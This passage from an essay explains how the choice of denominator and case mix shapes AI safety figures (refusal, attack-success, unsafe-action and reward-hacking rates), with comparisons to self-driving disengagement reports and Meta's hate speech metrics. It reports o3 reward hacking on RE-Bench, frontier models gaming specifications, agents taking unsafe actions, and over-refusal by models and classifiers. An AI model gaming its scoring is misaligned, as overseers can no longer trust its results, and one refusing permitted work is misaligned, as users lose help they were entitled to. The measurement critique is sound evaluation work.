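3. Calculate coverage and risk for the remaining answers.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and plot risk against coverage.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| Coverage | Model A: errors | Model A: risk | Model B: errors | Model B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
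| 20% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 7 of 50 | 14% | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| 100% | 32 of 100 | 32% | 40 of 100 | 40% |

Model A is better for someone who wants only the safest fifth of the answers or all of them, and model B is better for someone who wants the safest half. A single error rate would hide this. According to Kwon, a study by Traub and colleagues showed that comparing systems at one fixed threshold is a flaw, and found that a measure covering many thresholds changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

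The SimpleQA table gives only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. The original Llama has a risk of 81.9% at 18.8% coverage, and FLAME has 78.5% at 14.9%. One could test whether FLAME improved on the original model by making the original decline its 39 least confident answers per 1,000 questions, which would match FLAME's coverage. If at least 37 of those answers were wrong, FLAME's training achieved no more than a stricter confidence threshold would have.

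The right amount of abstention depends on the penalties for wrong answers and for declining, so it can't be read off a curve alone. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of d, a system should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds d. KnowRL's reward corresponds to a d of one third. Drawing the curve also requires a confidence score and an answer for the declined cases. Many agents provide neither, and an agent that failed before reaching a decision has no answer to recover.

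Kwon writes about software that reviews code and deletes review comments it rates as doubtful. The precision of the remaining comments rises if the deleted ones were more often wrong than average, but precision doesn't measure how many of the deleted comments identified real faults. Kwon therefore proposes auditing the deletions before marking a review as complete. The same check would work for a model's refusals. A person could read a sample and judge how many were justified.

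### Lost runs and missing verdicts

Some runs produce no usable result for reasons unrelated to the model's caution, such as a simulator crash, a missing log, or an AI judge's verdict that the scoring program cannot read. The benchmarks handle these cases in incompatible ways.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026), which tests whether misleading instructions and images can make agents carry out dangerous operations, always divides the number of successful attacks by its 108 cases, so a case with an unresolved verdict effectively counts as safe. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, remove missing runs and unreadable scores from the denominator and separately record how many valid scores remain. Zhang and colleagues, as described earlier, remove unresolved runs only if no violation has already been found.

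Suppose that 100 runs contain 10 known violations, 80 safe runs and 10 without a verdict. Dividing by all 100 runs gives a violation rate of 10%, and removing the unresolved runs gives 11.1%. If all the unresolved runs were violations, the true rate would be 20%. Reporting the range from 10% to 20% requires no assumption about the unresolved runs. Excluding them means assuming that they have the same violation rate as the others, which is doubtful if, for example, long and chaotic runs are more likely both to contain a violation and to leave the judge unable to reach a verdict.

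*FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against fraudsters. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the decision point, avoids every forbidden effect and takes the required safe step, so one that never reaches the decision point counts as a failure. The benchmark reports failures of the simulator or the infrastructure separately. Xu and colleagues also include a delivery robot's failed trips in their collision figures, so collisions on those trips still count.

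### When leaving cases out is justified

The case for exclusion is strongest when the model had no chance to behave well or badly, such as when the simulator crashed or the malicious instruction never reached the agent. Exclusion also gives the right figure for how likely an agent is to break the rule if it acts, and a company that has a person handle every declined case may care mostly about that. Unlike accuracy over all questions, a rate that excludes abstentions doesn't encourage a model to guess when it should abstain.

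A rate that leaves out refusals, abstentions and inaction works badly for comparing models that decline different cases. It can also rest on very few cases. For example, one more correct answer would have raised KnowRL's score from 5.7% to 8.6%. On 102 of the harder PhoneSafety cases, AutoGLM took neither a safe nor an unsafe action. It was therefore harmless in 100% of them and safe in 0%, and it had no score with inaction left out because no cases remained in the denominator.

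A matched test can help show whether inaction was a choice. Yang and colleagues pair each disguised harmful task with a permitted one that uses the same tools. In one pair, the agent has to enter a false $50,000 invoice either in the company's real financial system or in an isolated test copy. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, passed the safety check on 78.7% of the harmful tasks but completed only 4.6% of the permitted ones. Its safety score is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the danger, because it could rarely do similar work when permitted.

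## Diluting refusal and attack rates through the mix of cases

A test that counts every run and every refusal can still give a flattering result, because the overall rate depends on how many of the cases are easy. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on hard prompts, which press it to break a rule, and easy prompts, which are everyday requests. The company then updates the chatbot and repeats the test with many more easy prompts.

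| | Violations on hard prompts | Violations on easy prompts | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 21 of 200 (10.5%) |
| New version | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

The new version is worse on both kinds of prompt and produced twice as many violations in total, but its overall rate is less than half the old version's. This is Simpson's paradox: a pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are pooled, if their relative sizes differ between the versions.

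If w is the share of hard prompts, h the violation rate on hard prompts and e the rate on easy ones, then

overall rate = wh + (1 − w)e.

The new version's overall rate is 2% + 23% × w, where w is the share of hard prompts. That is below the old version's 10.5%, which came from a test with half hard prompts, whenever fewer than 37% of the new version's prompts are hard. The reversal disappears when both versions are tested on the same mix. The rate then rises from 10.5% to 13.5% if half the prompts are hard, and from 2.9% to 4.3% if a tenth are.

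### Over-refusal in tests and in ordinary use

The number of refusals per query depends on the mix of queries in the same way, and it counts justified and unjustified refusals together. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests, 5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and no other requests. If 1,000 queries include 20 harmful and 40 sensitive ones, it refuses 20 times, or 2%. If the next month's 1,000 queries include only 10 harmful ones and the same number of sensitive ones, it refuses 11 times, or 1.1%. The chatbot seems more helpful, although it treats each kind of request as it did before.

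In an earlier system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in tests of cyber-related coding, but also refused more harmless ones. Both changes would raise refusals per query, but only the first is an improvement.

An over-refusal rate avoids this confusion because its denominator contains only harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports this rate for requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. A matching set of harmful requests covers the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives results for the bare model, which developers use through a programming interface (API), and for the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions.

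| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, API | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

If the two sets were pooled into a single error rate, which model looks better would depend on the mix of requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Sonnet 5 would make fewer errors on the API than Fable 5.1 (2.0% against 2.7%). With 1% harmful requests, Fable 5.1 would make fewer (0.05% against 0.62%). The order changes when about 23% of the requests are harmful. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting the rates separately. It also warns that figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the tests, so comparing models within one card is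 safer than comparing them across cards.

People who use Fable 5.1 may meet unjustified refusals despite the 0% result. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it adds in production, which are separate AI systems that scan for dangerous requests. According to the same card, the classifiers will still block some harmless uses because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

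Other denominators give an idea of how much the classifiers matter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers in the earlier Fable 5 left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since a weaker model takes over when the safeguards are triggered, and presumably solves some of those tasks, the safeguards may well have affected more than 5.1% of the tasks in the test.

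| What the denominator counts | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% to 0.34% refused (Fable 5.1) | Does the model itself avoid sensitive subjects? |
| Sessions of ordinary use | Under 5% affected (Fable 5) | How often do classifiers step in, rightly or wrongly? |
| Terminal-Bench tasks | 5.1 points lost (Fable 5.1) | How much do the safeguards reduce success at command-line work? |

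None of these is an over-refusal rate for ordinary traffic, which would require a random sample of harmless queries and a judgment on each refusal. Anthropic came close for one kind of work by sampling cyber-related sessions from two older models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Of the four models, Fable 5.1 therefore has the lowest over-refusal rate in one test but the third lowest block rate in this one.

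Ordinary traffic would heavily dilute the over-refusal rate. If 2% of queries on claude.ai were harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of those and no other harmless query, it would wrongly refuse about one in 15,000 queries overall. Someone who asked only harmless questions on sensitive subjects would be wrongly refused about once in 300 queries.

Some tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deliberately use difficult cases, including those in its sections on "Challenging Prompts" and on hallucinations in "Cases Flagged by Users". Another section instead forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal coding traffic. A failure rate on flagged cases is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't estimate the rate an average user will experience.

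### What an attack success rate estimates

The mix of cases matters just as much when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for all similar patients. The following choices determine what it estimates:

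- **The goals tested**, meaning the forbidden things an attacker might want and how common each is in the test.
- **The success criterion**, which defines what counts as a harmful response.
- **The aggregation rule**, which turns the results of single attempts into a verdict on each goal, for example by counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds.

Attack conditions also matter, such as what the attacker knows about the model. Two rates support a conclusion about which model is safer only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues offer the analogy that no one would judge a drug by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another.

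Test sets of supposedly harmful prompts sometimes contain harmless ones. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had cited attack success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had weak safeguards.

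Harmless prompts inflate a test's attack success rate. If 20% of the prompts are harmless and a model answers all of those but only 10% of the harmful ones, its attack success rate is 28%. The model could then lower its score by refusing harmless prompts, so the test would reward over-refusal.

Mixing groups of queries can also hide a difference between them. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 by running an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic reports that the attacker obtained useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. The overall attack success rate is therefore 1%, but the rate is 2% for dual-use queries and 0% for harmful ones.

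The judge that applies the success criterion can create a difference where none exists. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models succeed equally often, 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates differ. For one model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed attacks (f) as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the other, t is 90% and f is 30%, which gives 60%. Another study found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting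 the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

### One attempt or many

The rule for aggregating responses can affect a reported attack success rate more than the choice of attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%. The study counted the first method as successful on a goal if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but collected only one response per goal for the second. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds 98% of the time. The two figures therefore cannot show which method is more effective.

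To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts 50 times without changing the wording. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single attempt with the same prompts, and 88% for the most successful of 17 attack methods, which also had about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the other methods scored below 60%. A study that introduces an attack and allows it many attempts should show that the attack beats simple repetition.

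The average attack success rate for single attempts does not determine the rate for repeated attempts. Suppose single attempts against each of two models succeed 20% of the time, averaged over 100 goals.

| | 1 attempt per goal | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 20 goals always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B: every goal succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

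Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference. Across most configurations of one model, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, while the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts varied. That share was higher when more goals had a small but real chance of success instead of almost none.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier estimate of 17% per attempt for Nvidia's Nemotron model, which assumed that every target was equally hard. If some targets were harder than others, the average chance per attempt must have been higher than 17%, because repeated attempts help little on targets where attacks almost never succeed.

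Dividing successful attacks by total attempts lowers the attack rate, as in Gray Swan's public competitions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, each with crucial help from a weaker second model. That is about 0.06% of requests, but a defender would want to know what share of exploits testers eventually completed and how long each took.

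### How the mix sets the headline in AURA-Eval

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides data for calculating how the mix of cases affects a safety rate for agents. The researchers started with 157 recorded agent tasks in which a risk arose without any attacker, cut each recording off at a risky moment, and created variations of it. Twenty models then wrote the agent's next thought and action, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether the action was safe.

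Of the 1,249 cases, 625 have a safe path, meaning the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm in question. The other 624 have no safe path, so the agent has to warn, ask, suggest an alternative or refuse. In one pair, the user wants the computer shut down at midnight. The agent can do this if all work is saved, but it should not if a video editor is still running and the screen shows a warning about data loss.

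The table shows the share of unsafe actions for one older open model and for the five models that Shang and colleagues class as frontier models, all of which now have successors. The last two columns show the overall rates that the formula gives for other mixes of cases.

| Model | No safe path | Safe path | Overall, as published | If 10% had no safe path | If 90% had no safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
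| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 5.4% | 18.8% | 8.1% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.2% | 6.6% | 19.4% | 9.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.0% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.2% | 12.0% | 41.6% | 17.9% | 65.3% |

Each frontier model's overall rate roughly triples between the two hypothetical mixes, although its behaviour is the same in both. Simpson's paradox could also mislead a buyer comparing models. The Llama model acted unsafely more often than Gemini in both kinds of case, but in a test where only 10% of cases had no safe path, Llama would score 17.9%, which looks better than Gemini's published 23.6%.

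The mix of cases can also change the ranking within one test. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest published rate, but Opus 4.6 would have the lowest if fewer than about 23% of cases had no safe path. Opus took roughly ten fewer unsafe actions than Sonnet in the 625 safe-path cases, a difference that could be chance. The absolute rates are also uncertain because a panel of AI judges gave the verdicts, and a larger panel of five agreed with human labels on 79% of the actions that people checked.

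The cases with a safe path and the cases without one each include different kinds of cases. When Shang and colleagues looked only at cases with a matched counterpart in the other group, Sonnet's unsafe rate on safe-path cases fell from 7.0% to 3.4%, which implies a rate of about 14% on the unmatched ones. Among cases without a safe path, the average unsafe rate across a selection of models was 60% when a variation removed human oversight and 38% when it made the action more harmful. A benchmark with a larger share of cases that removed oversight would have reported higher rates for the same models.

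The two groups are nearly equal in size largely because Shang and colleagues built cases in pairs. The split is not an estimate of how often agents face such situations at work, and nothing suggests that they chose it to flatter any model. They publish both rates for every model, so readers can apply a different mix.

### Reward hacking by task suite

The gap between groups can be much larger than in AURA-Eval. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

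A pooled rate would depend almost entirely on the share of runs that came from RE-Bench. Assuming a 30% rate on RE-Bench, the pooled rate would be 3.6% if RE-Bench made up a tenth of all runs and 15% if it made up half. An evaluator could lower the pooled rate to almost 0.7% just by adding more HCAST runs.

METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR also searched the two sets differently. On RE-Bench it read every run in the three task families where high scores had exposed cheating, while on HCAST a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR compared a similar monitor with a search for unusually high scores on another model's runs,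 each method missed cheating that the other found. More thorough searching on RE-Bench could therefore explain some of the gap.

The wording of a single task had much less effect than the choice of task. METR tried five versions of the prompt for one research problem, with 20 runs each, and o3 planned to cheat in 70% to 95% of runs, depending on the version. The lowest rates came from a plain instruction not to reward hack and from a prompt that presented the work as part of Alzheimer's research. The highest came from asking the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. With only 20 runs per version, these differences may be due to chance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprinted these results in September 2026.

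Later tests also showed that the rate depends on the tasks. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a Papernotes summary of a paper on agents that use software tools, models cheated more as tasks required longer chains of steps, and some models with rates near zero began to cheat on harder variants. A benchmark without those variants would have made these models look almost free of cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some with coding and some without, and found that all of them cheated, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Using several settings makes it less likely that one unusual set of tasks decides the ranking, but an average over the eight would still depend on which settings the researchers included.

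### When easy cases belong in the denominator

Measuring how often a system causes harm in use requires easy cases, because most use is easy. A random sample of traffic might contain too few hard cases to measure, so an evaluator can run many of them and then weight each group's rate by its share of real use. If 10% of real prompts are hard, the correct figures for the chatbot at the start of this section are 2.9% before the update and 4.3% after it. Both figures should include easy prompts, but the company made the mistake of changing their share between the two tests.

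If the share of hard prompts among users' requests had actually fallen from half to a tenth, the drop from 10.5% to 4.3% would be real, because a randomly chosen prompt would be less likely to end in a violation. But the drop would be due to users' easier requests, since the chatbot had become worse at handling both easy and hard prompts. Usually only the developer knows the real mix well enough to tell whether users' requests changed or only the mix used to calculate the rate.

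Evaluations also need easy cases to detect blanket refusal. In AURA-Eval, refusing always counts as safe, so an agent that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of 0%. The safe-path cases reveal this problem only through a separate measure, the share of safe responses that are outright refusals. That share was 10.7% for RealSafe-R1 32B, a model specially trained for safety, and 0.5% to 2.9% for the frontier models. Including the safe-path cases in the unsafe rate mainly lowers it.

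Weighting by ordinary use works best for accidents, such as an agent shutting down a computer with unsaved work. It is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers choose which requests to send. If they find a type of request that works, they can send it thousands of times, however rare it was in last month's traffic. A developer preparing for attacks needs the success rate on the goals attackers are likely to pursue, given as many attempts as they can make, with no everyday requests in the denominator.

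An average over all traffic can also differ from what many users experience. Fable 5.1's classifiers rarely affect someone who uses it to plan meals, but they may repeatedly block a security engineer who spends the day patching software. For that engineer, the block rate on defensive security work is a better guide than the share of all sessions affected.

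## When the organisation being judged supplies the denominator

Once a product is in public use, the company that runs it usually counts both the harms and the activity they are divided by. It can lower the rate without falsifying anything, either by recording more low-risk activity or by publishing the rate in the unit that gives the smallest number. A chatbot company with 200 serious incidents in a week, 10 million users and 500 million messages could report 20 incidents per million users or 0.4 per million messages. An outsider who sees only one of these rates cannot work out the other.

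### Miles per disengagement

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of such a rate. From 2014, California required companies that tested these cars on its public roads to report their autonomous miles and disengagements every year. In a disengagement, the system switched off because it detected a failure, or the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies and journalists divided the miles by the disengagements, so a higher figure looked better.

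Waymo (2019), Alphabet's self-driving company, announced that its cars had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, up from 5,595 the year before. Its test miles in California had risen from 352,000 to 1.2 million. Those figures imply about 63 disengagements in 2017 and about 110 in 2018, so the rate per mile roughly halved while the number of disengagements rose by about three quarters. If the roads were as difficult as before, the cars had improved. Waymo wrote that it sought out challenging places, but the two averages don't show how the mix of roads had changed.

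The mix of roads can change the average a great deal. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city centre and every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. If it drives 10,000 miles on each, it averages about 1,900 miles per takeover. With another 180,000 suburban miles, the same car averages about 10,300.

According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, co-founder and then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, wrote that companies chose demonstration routes carefully and avoided areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. Vogt also said that Cruise's own drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car would have coped. Vogt was competing with the companies he accused, and his accusation concerned demonstrations, so it is weak evidence that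 any company chose its test roads to improve its reported rate.

A move to harder roads can lower miles per disengagement. In 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Brad Templeton describes a later year in which Waymo's figure dropped sharply. Waymo attributed the drop to a new vehicle, and Templeton suggests that a shift from Silicon Valley to San Francisco's more complex streets may have contributed. A company that wanted a good figure would have a reason to delay such a move, even if its cars needed the experience.

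Companies also disagreed about what to count as a disengagement. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* reports that Apple changed its definition in mid-2018. Until July, Apple counted every time a driver took over and every time the software handed back control. After that, it counted only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

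| Period | Autonomous miles | Disengagements counted | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The second figure is more than 6,000 times the first, and hardly any of that difference can be due to better driving. Here Apple changed the numerator. It explained the change in a letter to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and called its earlier counts "over-inclusive", which makes concealment an unlikely motive. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) notes that there was no standard for reporting, so each company decided what to include.

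Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple's results improved the next year from one mile per disengagement to 118, while the company cut its test mileage significantly. The one-mile figure comes mostly from the months when Apple used the broad definition. Compared with the 2,005 miles per disengagement of late 2018, 118 would be a seventeenfold deterioration. Neither comparison is informative unless Apple used the same definition in both periods.

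In February 2020, a year after promoting its own result, Waymo said that the measure "does not provide relevant insights", according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports*. Cruise advertised its results after Vogt's criticism, citing 28,520 miles per disengagement for 2020 and no disengagements in the last three months of that year, as The Robot Report recorded. Companies evidently saw a benefit in a good figure, whatever they thought of the measure.

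The reported miles were also incomplete. The reports covered testing on public roads in California and left out simulation, private roads and other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* gives Waymo's shift from testing to deployment as the likely reason. The reports therefore left out more of Waymo's most mature service as it grew. State rules caused this exclusion, which would have made the industry's pooled figure look worse if the deployed cars needed fewer takeovers than the rest.

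The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that people used them that way anyway because the public had almost no other information.

### What California requires now

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that abolished disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and have little to do with safety. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the new reports as follows.

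| Report | What companies must record | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
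| Crashes | Crashes in California, in the format of the federal reports | Testing and deployment |
| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to begin reporting failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage. Mileage reports are monthly and separate testing with a driver from testing without one. The rules close the gap for deployed cars, which matters because Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. They also cover cars stuck in traffic, which the DMV had previously learned about only through social media and the news.

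The companies still supply both numbers. SFMTA (2025), the agency that manages San Francisco's streets and public transport, objected to several parts of a late draft. It called the definition of a system failure "entirely subjective", and perhaps more subjective than the old one. It also warned that a company might not count a car as immobilised while it waited 10 or 30 minutes for remote help, and that companies would have to judge for themselves which lanes were "active".

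It objects that the mileage total in the braking reports will include test miles that cannot produce a reportable event. More automated driving has taken place in San Francisco than anywhere else in California, but apart from freeways the city has virtually no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Suppose a company drives 900,000 test miles on the city's slower streets and 100,000 on faster roads, where it records 20 events. Its rate is 20 per million miles overall but 200 per million miles on the faster roads. The final rules kept both the 35 mph threshold and the word "active".

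SFMTA had also asked for mileage by county and large city, to help the DMV assess safety in different driving environments. The DMV declined, but it did require comparable driving conditions for heavy trucks. Companies that test these trucks need 500,000 miles before they can apply to test without a driver. They may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if the conditions, including road type, speed range, weather and traffic, are the same as or comparable to those planned for California.

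### Crashes per mile on the same roads

Santoro's view that self-driving cars have a usable denominator applies better to crashes than to disengagements, because a test driver's caution does not determine whether a crash happened. Still, crash totals alone are a poor measure of safety. The California State Assembly's briefing lists 927 crashes reported to the federal regulator in 12 months, with more in California than in any other state, but most testing and deployment has also taken place in California.

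To compare such cars with people, an analyst can work out how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same mix of roads:

expected crashes = the sum, over all kinds of road, of (autonomous miles × human crashes per mile).

Suppose a company drives 900,000 city miles, where human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, and 100,000 suburban miles, where they have 1. Human drivers would have had 3.7 crashes over those miles. If the company had 3, it did about 19% better than they would have. Against a statewide human average of 2 per million miles, which includes a lot of motorway driving, the same company would look 50% worse.

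Matching also removes most of the benefit of adding easy miles. If the company adds a million suburban miles with one crash, which is exactly the human rate there, its overall crash rate falls by a third, from 3 per million miles to 2. Its matched result gets slightly worse, going from 81% to 85% of the expected number of crashes, because it did no better than human drivers on the added miles.

In a 2025 Waymo study, Kusano and colleagues made this kind of comparison over 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is much stronger evidence of safety than miles per disengagement. The result still depends on the company's mileage by location, which the state's new reports do not contain, and on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. Crashes with serious injuries are less likely to go unreported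 than minor ones, but they are rare, so estimating their rate takes many millions of miles.

### Hate speech as a share of removals and as a share of views

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published a proactive rate for hate speech, which is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. The denominator excludes hate speech that Meta never acted on. The rate was about 97% on Facebook in 2021. Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed that year contained an internal estimate that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech on Facebook.

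Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40 of them, 39 found by its own systems and one after a user's report. The proactive rate is 97.5%, but the company has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The other 960 don't affect the proactive rate because its denominator includes only removed posts.

The proactive rate can rise when the company removes fewer posts. If its systems find 90 posts and users' reports lead to another 10 removals, the rate is 90%. If users then report half as many posts, perhaps because the reporting form has become harder to find, their reports lead to only 5 removals and the rate rises to 94.7% (90 of 95).

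Meta defends the proactive rate as a measure of how far the company relies on users to encounter and report abuse. For that purpose, removed content is a sensible denominator. In response to the leak, the company said that the 3% to 5% figure covered only removals, not other measures such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. In October 2021 Guy Rosen, then its vice-president for integrity, argued that prevalence was a better test of its efforts, and said that prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters.

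Prevalence is the share of all content views that are of violating content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of views, so the figure includes posts that its systems missed. Rosen put it at about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. Because prevalence counts every view of a hateful post, it is a much better guide to exposure than the number of posts removed, which counts a post once whether a million people saw it or nobody did.

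Its weakness is that the denominator includes everything else people look at. The table shows what could happen if a platform's users watched many more harmless videos.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All views | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Views of hate speech | 5 million | 8 million |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Prevalence has fallen by a fifth, but exposure to hate speech has risen by 60%. The extra viewing is dilution rather than padding, since people presumably wanted to watch the videos. Meta can respond that a share is the right measure of how clean a person's feed is, and that an absolute count would penalise any service for growing. If Meta also published the number of views, readers could see both effects. A single average also hides the fact that some people see far more hate speech than others, for example because they belong to a group that attracts it.

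Haugen's lawyers alleged in a complaint to the US securities regulator that the company's public statements about hate speech had misled investors. The gap between 97% and 5% doesn't establish the intent they alleged, because the company had published the definition of its proactive rate. Meta later hired the accountants EY to check its enforcement figures, and EY found them fairly stated. That audit doesn't settle the matter either, because even a correctly calculated proactive rate leaves out the hate speech that nobody found.

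### Per user or per message

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of a mental health emergency. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the figures for psychosis or mania were 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the first figure by about 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people a week. Signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm appeared for 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence. OpenAI called these rough estimates and said that the categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

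The rate per user is higher because most people in distress also send ordinary messages, and most users send several messages a week. If both figures count the same signs, then

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per affected user / messages per average user).

The last factor must be about one seventh to turn 0.07% into 0.01%. For example, the average user might send 21 messages a week and the average affected user might send 3 that show such signs. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the factor could be from about a fifteenth to nearly a quarter.

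Someone planning crisis support needs the number of people in distress, while an engineer designing a system to scan messages needs the share of messages. The share of messages is easier to dilute. If extra requests for recipes doubled the total number of messages, the share would halve without any change in anyone's distress. The share of users also falls when people who are not in distress join. If the number of weekly users grew from 800 million to a billion and the number in distress stayed at 560,000, the rate would drop from 0.07% to 0.056%.

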